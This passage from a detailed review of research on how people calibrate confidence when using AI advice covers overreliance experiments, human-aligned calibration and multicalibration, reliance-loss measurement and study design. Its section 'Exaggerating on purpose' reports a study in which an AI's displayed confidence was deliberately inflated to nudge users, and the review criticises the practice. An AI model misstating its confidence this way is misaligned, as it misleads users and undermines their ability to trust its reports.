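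The results can't show how often AI misleads people, and the researchers don't claim that they do. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which was easy to build into their survey. When they gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on a question about a character's car in an Italian comedy but were often right on the others.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose people with access to an AI end up right 90% of the time when it is right, in line with the 93% of right answers that people followed in Shaw and Nave's experiment. When it is wrong, suppose they are right 9.2% of the time, as in the film experiments. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of the questions, people do better with it than without it when

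$$0.90\,a + 0.092\,(1-a) > 0.275, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a > 0.23$$

Even an AI that was right on a quarter of these questions would have made people slightly more accurate than they were alone, though they would still have been badly overconfident.

The objection also affects what we can conclude about people's judgement from the results. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the sharp drop in how often people declined to answer can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants didn't know that. Most people have mainly asked chatbots questions the chatbot can answer, and six film questions gave participants little chance to learn that these were different. Relying on the AI was a mistake in this case, but it may have come from a reasonable general expectation. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the drop is as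 large when the AI is usually right, in which case answering would often be the correct response.

A smaller complication is that the researchers accepted broad answers, such as green, brown or blue for the colour of an animated turtle and "a car" for the character's vehicle. People without the AI could score with an obvious guess, and some of the fall in accuracy probably comes from people who gave up such a guess for a specific wrong answer from the AI. The AI still did harm in those cases, but that doesn't mean people abandoned things they knew. Choosing questions by the AI's performance also distorts calibration scores, as in the Irvine experiments.

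### What incentives and feedback changed

The payment rule in the film experiments made answering worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure. By that standard, almost everyone answered too often. In experiment 3, paid participants both with and without AI would have earned more by declining every question. Those without AI gave 27 right and 32 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about half a cent per question. Those with AI gave 16 right and 76 wrong answers and lost 6 cents per question.

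Payment made people more careful. In experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the stakes, payment raised the share of declined questions from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The two increases are similar in percentage points, but payment roughly quadrupled the odds of declining with the AI and raised them by only about half without it. The researchers had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payment, but they did not find this in any of the three paid experiments. Even with payment, people with the AI declined far less often than people without it.

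Accuracy with the AI also rose by 5 to 7 points in each experiment when money was at stake. Paid participants asked for the AI's advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in experiment 3), but that can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy rose just as much in experiment 4, where the advice always appeared. They probably rejected more of the advice they saw. They might also have looked answers up, which the researchers didn't record, but people without the AI could have done the same, and payment didn't make them more accurate in experiments 3 and 4.

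In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each right answer and gave them immediate feedback. Accuracy improved, especially when the chatbot was right, but wrong advice still made people less accurate than they were without it. The experiment can't show how much payment and feedback each contributed, because participants received both. Feedback could plausibly do more, since it tells people that the chatbot makes mistakes, while payment only gives them a reason to consider whether it does.

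A bonus for accurate self-assessment had no visible effect in the logic study. Participants with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.5 points without the bonus and by 3.8 points with it. A bonus may not help much if people lack the information to judge themselves accurately, and the low AUC suggests that these participants lacked it.

### Accurate but underconfident

Using AI can also leave people less confident than they should be. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, had people make diagnostic decisions. They varied how much help people got with keeping the relevant facts in mind and with judging what those facts indicate, both of which a diagnosis requires.

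People who made the decisions unaided were the best calibrated. Those who handed only the judgement to AI became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident.

The underconfident group may have felt at least as sure of their answers as the others did. Their accuracy may have risen more than their confidence, as in these invented figures.

| Help with the decision | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
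|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| Judgement | 68% | 78% | +10 |
| Memory and judgement | 88% | 78% | −10 |

People in the last two rows are equally confident, but the second kind of help makes answers more accurate, so the first group is overconfident and the second is underconfident. This is the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found in language models. Here, the AI's help makes the task easier. The effect could also reconcile these results with the film experiments, where people were 76% confident in answers that were mostly wrong. If the AI had been right and their accuracy had been 90%, the same confidence would have been 14 points too low.

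Another possibility is that handing over the whole task actually lowers confidence. People who have neither kept track of the facts nor weighed them have little of their own thinking to draw on when they rate their confidence, while people who have handled the facts themselves may credit the AI's conclusion partly to their own work. Confidence ratings could help distinguish the two explanations, even without comparing them with accuracy. If the second is right, people should be less confident with both kinds of help than with judgement support alone.

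Cheatle and Banks note that underconfidence is a known driver of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily. People who doubt their own part in a good result may leave even more of the next decision to the AI. If they are free to decline questions, they may also withhold correct answers. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, a person who is right 88% of the time but only 45% sure would decline every question. This is the opposite of the mistake people made with the film questions.

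## Whether calibrated confidence is the right target for joint decisions

Even a careful user can be unable to decide well using an AI's calibrated probabilities. Showing these probabilities has advantages and is the usual advice to designers, but some researchers have proposed a different target.

### The case for calibrated probabilities

Take a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient, with an AI that estimates the probability $p$ that the patient will benefit. A treatment that works gains the patient $g$, and one that fails costs $l$ in side effects. As with answering a question that one could decline, treating is the better choice when

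$$p > c = \frac{l}{g+l}$$

For a mild drug whose harm when it fails is a quarter of its benefit when it works, $c$ is 0.2, and for an operation whose harm is four times its benefit, $c$ is 0.8.

The doctor can use a calibrated number for both decisions by comparing it with whichever threshold applies, without knowing how the model works. If the number were 10 points too high, she would have to notice and correct the error. In Li, Yang and colleagues' experiments with city photographs, most people didn't notice an error of that size.

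If the doctor had only the AI's number to go on, her best rule would be to treat whenever it exceeded $c$. But one reason to leave the decision to her is that she knows things the AI doesn't, such as how the patient looks and moves. She has to combine the number with her own judgement, and calibration doesn't ensure that she can do this well.

### A calibrated number that a sensible doctor can't use

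Suppose the AI's confidence that the treatment will help is always 0.4 or 0.8, and the doctor's own confidence, before she sees the AI's, is low or high. The four combinations are equally common. The table gives the true probability of benefit for each (all figures are invented).

| | AI's number is 0.4 | AI's number is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence is low | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Doctor's confidence is high | 0.70 | 0.65 |
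| Average | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because the average in each column equals the AI's stated confidence. The doctor's judgement is also informative, since patients benefit 67.5% of the time when her confidence is high and 52.5% when it is low.

Combining the two causes trouble. When her confidence is high, the chance of benefit falls from 0.70 to 0.65 as the AI's number rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so a higher number should make her slightly less confident of a benefit. When the AI's number is 0.8, the chance of benefit is much higher if she has doubts (0.95) than if her confidence is high (0.65).

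Suppose a treatment that works gains 1 unit and one that fails loses 4, so that $c$ is 0.8. Treating a patient is then worth $5p - 4$ on average, which is +0.75 when $p$ is 0.95 and −0.75 when $p$ is 0.65. The average is also negative in both cells where the AI's number is 0.4. The best rule is therefore to treat only when the AI's number is 0.8 and the doctor has doubts. This gains an average of 0.75 on a quarter of patients, or about 0.19 per patient overall.

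No sensible doctor would follow that rule, because it tells her to treat when she is doubtful and to withhold treatment when she and the AI are both confident. If she treats the doubtful cases, she will treat the confident ones as well, and the gains and losses cancel out. The best she can do is zero, which she could also get by never treating anyone, so the AI has not helped her even though it is perfectly calibrated.

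The loss depends on the threshold. At $c = 0.5$, she should treat in every cell except the one where both she and the AI are doubtful, and common sense suggests the same. In this example, following common sense leads to a loss only when $c$ lies between 0.65 and 0.95, and the loss is largest at 0.8.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true probability, yet every monotone decision rule does worse than the best rule. They call a rule monotone if someone who acts at one pair of confidence levels, the AI's and their own, would also act if either or both were higher.

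The proof uses the pattern in the right-hand column. At one value of the AI's number, the true probability is above $c$ when the person's confidence is lower and below $c$ when the person's confidence is higher. A monotone rule has to act at least as often when the person's confidence is higher. If it acts more often then, swapping the two rates improves it. If it acts equally often in both cases, acting less when confidence is higher or more when confidence is lower improves it. The rest of the proof consists of choosing how common each case is, so that the AI's numbers match the averages and the person's confidence still rises with the true probability overall.

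Giving the AI a better model of its data doesn't remove the problem. The problem can arise even when the AI reports the exact probability of the outcome given its data, because the doctor's confidence also depends on information the AI doesn't have.

The theorem shows that the problem can occur, but not that it is common. It also assumes a rational user in a limited sense, because a doctor who had the table in front of her could follow the strange rule and benefit from it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that real users are unlikely to discover such a rule, which seems right. In data from four prediction tasks, they found that the higher the AI's number was, the more people raised their confidence, whatever their initial confidence.

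### Human-alignment and its theorem

The remedy is to require that the true probability never falls when either confidence rises. Let $b$ be the AI's number, $h$ the person's own confidence, and $Y = 1$ the outcome in question. The AI's confidence is $\alpha$-aligned with the person's if

$$P(Y=1\mid b',h') - P(Y=1\mid b'',h'') \le \alpha \quad\text{whenever}\quad b'\le b''\ \text{and}\ h'\le h''$$

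The definition lets us ignore up to a fraction $\alpha/2$ of the cases at each level of the person's confidence. Alignment is perfect when $\alpha = 0$. In the doctor's table the worst violation is $0.95 - 0.65$, so $\alpha$ is 0.30. Human-aligned calibration means the AI's confidence is both $\alpha$-aligned and calibrated to within $\alpha$.

An AI can have either property without the other. The AI in the table is calibrated but not aligned. If we halved all of a perfectly aligned AI's confidence values, it would stay aligned, because their order wouldn't change, but it would no longer be calibrated.

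The main theorem is that if the AI's confidence is $\alpha$-aligned, some monotone rule comes within

$$\alpha\left(g + \tfrac{3}{2}\,l\right)$$

of the best possible expected payoff. With perfect alignment, a monotone rule is the best rule.

The proof is easy when alignment is perfect. The best rule is to treat whenever the true probability exceeds $c$. Under perfect alignment, that probability never falls as $b$ or $h$ rises, so once it exceeds $c$, further increases in either cannot bring it back down to $c$. The best rule is therefore monotone.

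Here is a slightly simplified proof for approximate alignment. For each level of her own confidence, the doctor finds the lowest AI number at which treating is worthwhile, either at that level or at a lower one, and treats whenever the AI's number is at least that high. This rule is monotone. It sometimes treats patients whose probability of benefit is below $c$, but alignment keeps that probability at or above $c - \alpha$, so each such mistake loses at most $\alpha(g+l)$. The ignored cases can add another $\alpha l/2$, and the two losses sum to the bound.

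The bound is loose. For the doctor's table it allows a loss of $0.30 \times 7 = 2.1$ units per patient, but the actual loss was 0.19. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it allows 0.07, so the guarantee is useful only when alignment is nearly perfect. It also shows only that a good monotone rule exists, and people still have to find that rule.

### Repairing the numbers with multicalibration

An AI is multicalibrated if its numbers are calibrated within each of several groups of cases as well as overall. For alignment, the groups should be levels of the user's own confidence. In the example, the AI would first ask the doctor how confident she was. If her confidence was low, the AI would replace 0.4 with 0.10 and 0.8 with 0.95. If her confidence was high, it would replace 0.4 with 0.70 and 0.8 with 0.65. Treating whenever the new number is at least 0.8 would then be both common sense and the best rule.

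The proof that this works in general is short. If every number is within $\alpha/2$ of the true probability in its group, then for $b' \le b''$,

$$P(Y=1\mid b',h') \le b' + \tfrac{\alpha}{2} \le b'' + \tfrac{\alpha}{2} \le P(Y=1\mid b'',h'') + \alpha$$

which is the condition for alignment.

The repair adds the doctor's information to the AI's numbers rather than just relabeling them. If we treat each number as confidence that the patient will benefit, the AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.84.

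That also creates practical difficulties. The AI has to learn the user's confidence before it shows its own. Developers need enough past cases to estimate the true probability for each combination of human and AI confidence, and the number needed grows quickly as $\alpha$ shrinks. A doctor who sees 0.65 and mentally raises it because she is also confident will count her own opinion twice. And if working with an AI gradually shifts people's self-confidence, as Li, Yang and colleagues suggest, a correction fitted to their earlier confidence will become inaccurate.

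### A card game with an adjustable AI

The 2023 paper has only weak evidence that alignment helps real people. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 existing predictions by 471 Americans, who judged paintings, city photographs, sarcasm and incomes with an AI's help. People using the AI outperformed it only on the city photographs, where alignment was best. But the four tasks differ in many other ways, and among the other three, better alignment didn't consistently go with better performance relative to the AI. On incomes, the worst-aligned task, people using the AI predicted the outcome with an AUC of 79.9%, almost equal to the AI's 80.0%. On paintings, where alignment was much better, their AUC was 82.0%, compared with the AI's 86.7%.

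*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and gave their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. Each person played 24 rounds, winning or losing a point in each, and earned 12 pence per point at the end.

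The researchers designed the AI to be calibrated. Each confidence value it gave applied to two piles, one with more red cards than the value implied and the other with fewer by the same amount. The researchers kept the AI the same and varied the alignment by changing which cards people saw.

Suppose the AI gives 62%, and the pile contains either 30 or 50 red cards (counts invented for illustration). In the group with the worst alignment, the sampling favoured black cards from the redder pile and red cards from the blacker one. At the study's sampling odds, people would see about 54% red from the pile with 50 red cards and 73% red from the pile with 30. People who felt surer of red would therefore be facing the pile with fewer red cards, the same mismatch the doctor had when the AI's number was 0.8.

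A second group saw cards biased in the opposite direction, and a third saw an unbiased sample. A fourth saw the same misleading samples as the first, but with AI numbers that the researchers had multicalibrated using data from 302 other players. The main groups had about 100 people each.

| Cards that people saw | Largest alignment error | ECE of the AI's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's number | 0.20 | 0.036 |
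| Biased towards the AI's number, AI multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| Biased away from the AI's number | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |

When their first guess was the less likely colour, people in the two well-aligned groups switched to the more likely colour at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the worst-aligned group. Better calibration can't explain this, because the worst-aligned group had the lower ECE.

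The theorem doesn't explain most of it either. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how accurate the best monotone rule would have been in each group and found barely any difference, so people in the worst-aligned group could in principle have done almost as well as the others. A simpler explanation is that their cards had been biased towards the AI's number. When they guessed wrong, the AI's number often favored the same wrong answer, so it couldn't help them correct the mistake.

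So far, the measured benefit of aligning an AI's confidence with its users' confidence is small. The fairest test of multicalibration compares the two groups that saw the same kind of cards but different AI confidence values. Multicalibration raised the share of best guesses by about 2 percentage points, whether or not people had started with the right colour, but the evidence was strong only when they had. The researchers expect a larger effect from finer bins or more calibration data, which is plausible because the largest alignment error had fallen only from 0.20 to 0.12.

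### Exaggerating on purpose

Human-alignment helps users who use the AI's confidence scores sensibly, but many people give them too little weight. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked whether an AI could compensate by showing more confidence than it had.

The researchers first collected several thousand responses on the same four kinds of task. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. People moved a slider to give an answer and their confidence, saw the advice, and could then adjust the slider, which they did about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would adjust the slider and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the change to the AI's displayed confidence that would most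 improve people's predicted final answers.

The change had two parameters. If $A > 0$ is the log-odds of the AI's preferred answer, the person sees

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha A+\beta)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a slope and has nothing to do with alignment. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the person sees the original confidence. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, an answer at 60% appears as 80%, one at 75% as 89%, and one at 90% as 96%. The AI's recommendations and their order by confidence stay the same, so its AUC doesn't change.

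Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the fitted version on 50 new American participants per task, showing each person either the original or the exaggerated confidence. They repeated two of the tasks in Britain, where exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The gain across both countries was statistically significant ($p = 0.009$), though each version of each task had only about 25 people per country.

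Exaggerating the AI's confidence can improve joint decisions. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and 70% sure, but switches to the AI's answer only if its confidence is at least 10 points above hers. On a two-option question, she disagrees with the AI, whose confidence is 75%, and keeps her answer. If their errors are independent, the AI's answer has a 56% chance of being right and hers 44%, so she should have switched. She does switch if the AI's confidence is displayed as 89%. But exaggeration also makes her switch when the AI's confidence is really 60% and is displayed as 80%, even though her own answer then has a 61% chance of being right.

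Exaggeration is therefore most useful when the AI is much better than the person. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the AI was 26 and 17 points more accurate than people, than for sarcasm and incomes, where it led by 5 and 8 points. In Li, Yang and colleagues' experiment, where the AI led by only about 5 points, an overconfident AI helped people less than a calibrated one. The instructions in the slider tasks may also have contributed, because they gave the AI's accuracy as about 80% when it was right on 90% of the paintings. If the later participants read the same figure, exaggeration partly made up for that understatement.

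#### Honesty and long-run trust

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users and say that the method is not suitable for practical use. They suggest thinking of the method as a nudge: if people underreact to 70%, showing them a higher number might leave them with a more accurate belief. This is a fair point about people who underreact, but the researchers applied the same transformation to everybody, so someone who already reads 70% as 70% ends up with a false belief.

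An exaggerated number is also useful only for the decision its designers had in mind. Suppose the person in the example also uses it to decide whether to pay for a second opinion, which she wants whenever the chance of being right is below 75%. If the system shows 80% for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, she will skip a second opinion she would have wanted. A calibrated number would have worked for both decisions, even if its designers didn't know about the second.

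The gains may not last either. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't learn that answers marked 80% were right less than 80% of the time. Regular users could learn this, and would then have good reason to discount the numbers. Designers could respond by exaggerating more, which would give users reason to discount the numbers further. Disclosing the exaggeration would not solve the problem, since people in Li, Yang and colleagues' experiment who knew that an AI was overconfident trusted it less and missed more of its right answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's behaviour stays fixed, so they did not estimate how long the gains would last.

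If people underuse an AI because they underestimate it, designers can tell them how often it is right and how often people like them are right. This corrects the underestimate without misstating the AI's confidence. Calibrated confidence is the better default when many people will use the number for decisions nobody has foreseen.

### Discrimination before calibration

Exaggerating an AI's confidence leaves its AUC unchanged, so it can't help anyone separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, a perspective piece in *PNAS Nexus*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue that this separation deserves more attention. They note that people tend to trust an AI more when it reports high confidence, even when it is wrong. An AI should therefore report higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong.

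Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this into a model and tested it. In the model, an AI is right with probability $\theta$, and its confidence (in log-odds) follows one normal distribution for right answers and a lower one for wrong answers. The distance between the two, in standard deviations, is $d$, and the AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person who is right with probability $c_h$ follows the AI whenever its confidence implies a better chance than that. Their combined accuracy is

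$$c_h\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + \theta\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(c_h)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta)}{d}-\frac{d}{2}$$

Here $\Phi(r)$ is the share of the AI's right answers that the person rejects, and $\Phi(r+d)$ is the share of its wrong answers that they reject. The first term covers the questions where they keep their own answer, and the second covers those where they follow the AI and it is right.

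According to the formula, better discrimination can make up for much lower accuracy. A person who is right 55% of the time would reach a combined accuracy of 66% with either an AI that is right 66% of the time and has an AUC of 0.60, or an AI that is right only 56% of the time but has an AUC of 0.80.

In the experiment, 110 people watched coloured dots move for three seconds and said which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their own. After each of the 100 rounds they learnt the right answer. The researchers assigned each person to one of five AIs. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each group's unaided accuracy.

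| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

People did almost as well as the formula allows. The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped them significantly more than the three AIs that were more accurate but had lower AUCs. It helped about as much as the AI that had the same AUC and was right 66% of the time, although with 21 to 23 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

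An AUC of 0.99 is far above the 0.75 to 0.78 that the Irvine team measured for its models' internal confidence. The value of discrimination also depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows nothing about the subject should always follow the AI, so its confidence makes no difference to their accuracy. This is also why the Irvine readers' answers didn't improve along with their confidence.

Calibration doesn't appear in the formula because the model assumes that people know how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. They could have learnt this over 100 rounds with feedback. Ordinary chatbot users rarely get feedback like that, so the confidence the AI reports to them has to be calibrated from the start.

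Calibration and discrimination hardly compete as goals, though. Li and Steyvers note that developers can often recalibrate a finished model by rescaling its confidence, while improving discrimination typically requires changing its design or training. Discrimination deserves priority during development because it limits how much anyone can gain from the model's confidence. Calibrating the model afterwards lets people get that gain even if they never see the AI's track record.

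### Separating two ways of losing accuracy

People using an AI may do worse than they could because they rely on it too much or too little overall, or because they rely on it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure the loss from each. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person ends up with the AI's answer. Counting how often people accept wrong answers and reject right ones would instead judge them by information they didn't have.

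Consider 100 two-option questions on which a person and an AI disagree, so that exactly one of them is right each time (invented figures).

| | AI shows high confidence | AI shows low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 60 | 40 |
| AI is right | 45 | 10 |
| Person follows the AI | 28 | 12 |

Guo and colleagues compare the person with several reference scores:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI (55 right) and never following it (45 right), so it is 55.
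- The benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who sees the same information. They follow the AI only when its confidence is high, and get $45 + 30 = 75$ right.
- The difference of 20 is the most that combining the person and the AI can add.

The person follows the AI 40 times, while a rational decision-maker would do so 60 times. If all 40 had come from the high-confidence column, the person would have scored $30 + 5 + 30 = 65$, the best possible score at their reliance level. Assuming they choose at random within each column, their actual score is $21 + 8 + 3 + 21 = 53$, which is below the baseline.

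The loss from relying too little on the AI is $(75-65)/20 = 0.5$. The loss from following it on the wrong questions, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, is $(65-53)/20 = 0.6$. The two losses add up to more than 1 because the person would have done better by always following the AI.

Counting errors exaggerates the same person's overreliance. They accept 16 of the AI's wrong answers, but the rational decision-maker accepts 15, because some confident answers are wrong and the available information doesn't show which. The usual definition therefore counts even perfect use of the AI as overreliance.

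The size of each loss suggests what to fix. Guo and colleagues propose telling people how accurate the AI is if they misjudge its overall accuracy, and improving displays or incentives if they know its accuracy but still choose badly between its answer and their own. Applying the method to three published experiments, they found sources of loss that were missing from the original interpretations. Their benchmark assumes a decision-maker who perfectly uses all the information, including patterns like the one in the doctor's table. A user who doesn't find such a strange rule would therefore show discrimination loss, even if they had used the AI as sensibly as anyone could expect.

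With the same figures, exaggeration can achieve little on its own. Suppose it persuades the person to follow the AI 60 times instead of 40, and 70% of the answers they follow are still high-confidence ones. Their reliance level is now ideal and their score rises from 53 to 57, but they still miss 18 of the possible 75 right answers, all because of discrimination loss. If they had kept following the AI only 40 times but learnt to choose the high-confidence answers, they would have scored 65.

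## How to design a measurement of the gap

The main experiments on people's confidence asked for different things, offered different response scales and chose their questions in different ways.

| Study | Kind of confidence | Response scale | Choice of questions | Main scores | Level of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Internal confidence, confidence in the AI | 0–100% | 40 per person, balanced across bands of internal confidence | ECE, AUC | ECE for the whole group, AUC for each person |
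| Colombatto and Fleming | Attributed confidence | 0–100 slider | Matched choices by human and AI agents | Difference in average rating | Kind of agent |
| Kim, Liao and colleagues | Confidence in the AI, self-confidence | 1–5 | 8, AI right on 4 | Average rating, agreement | Groups of people |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Confidence in the AI, self-confidence | 1–5 | 8, AI right on 4 | Average rating, agreement | Single answers |
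| Warren and colleagues | Perceived accuracy of the answer | 1–5 | 1 screenshot per person | Average rating | One rating per person |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Stated confidence, self-confidence | 51–100% | 40 per stage, AI right on 32 | Distance between averages | Person |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-confidence | "Unsure" to "certain"; estimated score | 20 logic problems | Overestimate, AUC | Person |
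| Shaw and Nave | Self-confidence | One overall percentage | 7 with tempting wrong answers | Confidence minus accuracy | Person |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Declining to answer, self-confidence | Answer or decline; 0–100 | 6 that the AI usually gets wrong | Share declined | Groups of people |

### Which results are comparable

The two medical studies are the most alike, because Villavicencio and colleagues adapted their measures from Kim, Liao and colleagues. Even so, people who saw no sign of uncertainty agreed with the AI on 80.9% of answers in the earlier study and 67.4% in the later one. That difference is more than twice the effect of any hedge or display on overall agreement. So it makes sense to compare the effects of the signals across these studies, but not the levels of agreement.

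The overconfidence figures are even less comparable. People using AI were overconfident by 18 points in the logic study and by about 66 in the unpaid film experiment that asked for ratings. The film group was less confident than the logic group, but the AI was wrong on almost all the film questions.

Papers can also use the same term for different measures. In their tests of models' stated confidence, ffrench-Constant and colleagues define the "calibration gap" as a model's average confidence minus its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues define it as human expected calibration error (ECE) minus model ECE.

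### Choosing the decision and the confidences

A new study should start from a decision that someone has to make. Suppose staff at a library enquiry desk use a chatbot and can either pass on its answer or look it up. Looking it up takes 5 minutes, and a wrong answer takes an hour to put right. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, checking is worthwhile when

$$60(1-p) > 5, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 0.92$$

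The main comparison is between the staff's confidence in the AI and the AI's internal confidence, especially near 0.92. A staff member who is 40% confident in answers that are right 20% of the time will check them anyway, so this error does no harm here, although expected calibration error (ECE) counts it in full.

If staff often have their own answers, researchers should also measure their confidence in those answers. Villavicencio and colleagues found that people rated their confidence in their own final answers 0.80 points higher than their confidence in the AI's, on a five-point scale. Perfectly consistent people would also show a difference, so this isn't necessarily a bias towards their own judgement. Suppose someone is 80% sure of every yes-or-no answer they give and agrees with the AI on two-thirds of them. When they disagree, they must be 20% sure of the AI's answer. Their confidence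 in the AI then averages 60%, which is 20 points below their confidence in themselves. Researchers should report both confidence ratings separately for cases where people agree with the AI and cases where they disagree.

### Sampling questions, or reweighting them

The simplest choice is a random sample of real enquiries. But if the chatbot is right 85% of the time, a sample of 40 questions will include only about six wrong answers, and the estimated share of these that one person accepts will have a standard error of about 20 percentage points. To get more errors, researchers can include more answers with low internal confidence, then weight the results to match the natural mix.

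If a band of internal confidence contains a share $\pi_k$ of real questions and a share $s_k$ of the sample, each answer in that band gets the weight

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k}{s_k}$$

The invented model in the section on the Irvine experiments gave 80% of its answers an internal confidence of 0.8 and the rest 0.3, but the balanced sample contained equal numbers of each. Dividing each group's share of the benchmark by its share of the sample gives weights of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Weighted accuracy is then 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.70, the same as on the whole benchmark, and the reader who always said 70% no longer appears overconfident. For AUC, each pair of a right and a wrong answer has a weight equal to the product of the two answers' weights.

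Weighting makes the estimates less precise. A common measure of the effective number of answers is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which in this example is about 29 for a sample of 40. Weights also can't undo the sample's effect on the participants, who may have become warier after seeing so many doubtful answers. They can't supply missing cases either. For example, no weighting of the film data could show how often people decline to answer when the AI is reliable.

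### Collecting answers and confidence

Participants should answer each question and rate their confidence before they see the AI's answer. After seeing it, they should rate the chance that the AI is right, then give a final answer and a new confidence rating. The Irvine participants answered only after reading the AI's explanation, so their data can't show which questions they would have got right alone. Answering first may make people more attached to their own view. To measure that effect, some participants should see the AI's answer immediately.

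Payment also affects what people report. Steyvers and Peters note that appearing over- or underconfident can be the best strategy under some rewards, for instance when avoiding confident mistakes matters most. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying participants according to the Brier score.

Researchers need the model's internal and stated confidence for the same text that people read. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on models' confidence before and after reasoning, explains that the point at which a model states its confidence determines what information the figure can reflect. A figure that the model writes first can't reflect a mistake that emerges in its later reasoning. In the Irvine multiple-choice experiments, internal confidence came from the model's first response, before it wrote the explanation. Asking for P(True) again after the explanation would show whether the model's confidence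 had changed.

Researchers should save the text and record the exact model version. Steyvers and colleagues call the model in their trivia experiments GPT-4o but list the version as gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model. Researchers should also decide in advance how to score refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse difficult questions look better calibrated.

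Errors in marking the answers can be just as damaging. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) first marked trivia answers with a program that often missed a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Human checks showed that the program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the program, Mistral's measured accuracy rose by 13 points, and the model fell from first to third of four in how informative its confidence was. Steyvers and colleagues had people mark the 336 trivia answers they had selected for their study and found 97% agreement with the automatic marks.

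### Reporting the gap and reliance

Four results for each pair of confidences would cover most of what readers need: signed bias (average confidence minus accuracy), the Brier score, AUC with half credit for ties, and the average item-by-item difference. Subtracting the model's signed bias from the person's cancels accuracy and leaves the difference in average confidence. The Brier score is a better single score than ECE, which doesn't reward honest probabilities. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports this criticism of ECE, among others.

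Confidence intervals around these figures should account for the person and the model having judged the same answers. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap, which draws a random sample of questions with replacement 1,000 times and recalculates one of the paper's calibration scores each time. To measure the gap, researchers should keep each question's human ratings and model confidence together when resampling, and should also resample the participants. According to the paper, its intervals need not contain the original estimate. This is probably partly because resampling adds noise, which tends to raise calibration error.

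A study needs to report reliance separately for right and wrong AI answers, and for cases where the person's first answer agreed or disagreed with the AI's. Together with the confidence shown on each question, these counts are also enough to calculate the benchmark that Guo and colleagues proposed.

A live condition should then test the confidence display with people using it, which the Irvine team's simulation of its matching rule couldn't do. Participants could use the display for several hundred questions. Some would learn immediately whether each answer was right, while others would get feedback late and only on some answers, as they might at the library desk. Comparing early and late questions would show whether participants learn to use the display or begin to ignore it. A final stage without AI, and a control group that never has it, would show whether the AI had changed people's self-confidence.

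### Why one person's ECE is mostly noise

Splitting forty answers into four equal bins puts ten in each bin. If the true accuracy in a bin is 50%, the observed accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/10}$, or about 16 percentage points. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error, these chance errors add up instead of cancelling.

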